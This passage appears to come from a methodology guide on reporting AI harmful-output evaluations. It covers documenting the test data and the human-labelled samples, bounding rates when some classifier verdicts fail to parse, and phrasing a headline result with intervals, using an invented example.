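| Source of test data | Where the texts came from, when, how the evaluator selected them, and which model wrote any synthetic ones |
| Human-labelled sample | Its size, how the evaluator drew it, who labelled it, how often they agreed, and the error rates for each system |

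Parse failures matter more when they are concentrated in one system's replies. If 5% of the verdicts cannot be parsed and 20% of the rest are "harmful", the rate for the full set could be between 19% and 24%. Publishing both limits is better than silently dropping the failures. If the texts cannot be released for privacy reasons, the evaluator can usually still release the verdicts and human labels, with a category for each text, so that others can recompute the rates.

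The headline result can still be short, as in this example for the invented sample of 100 labelled replies: "An estimated 20% of replies were harmful (95% interval 13% to 27%), based on human labels for 100 randomly chosen replies and 1,100 classifier verdicts. The classifier flagged 35% with the main prompt and 29% to 41% with seven other prompts that used the same definition."
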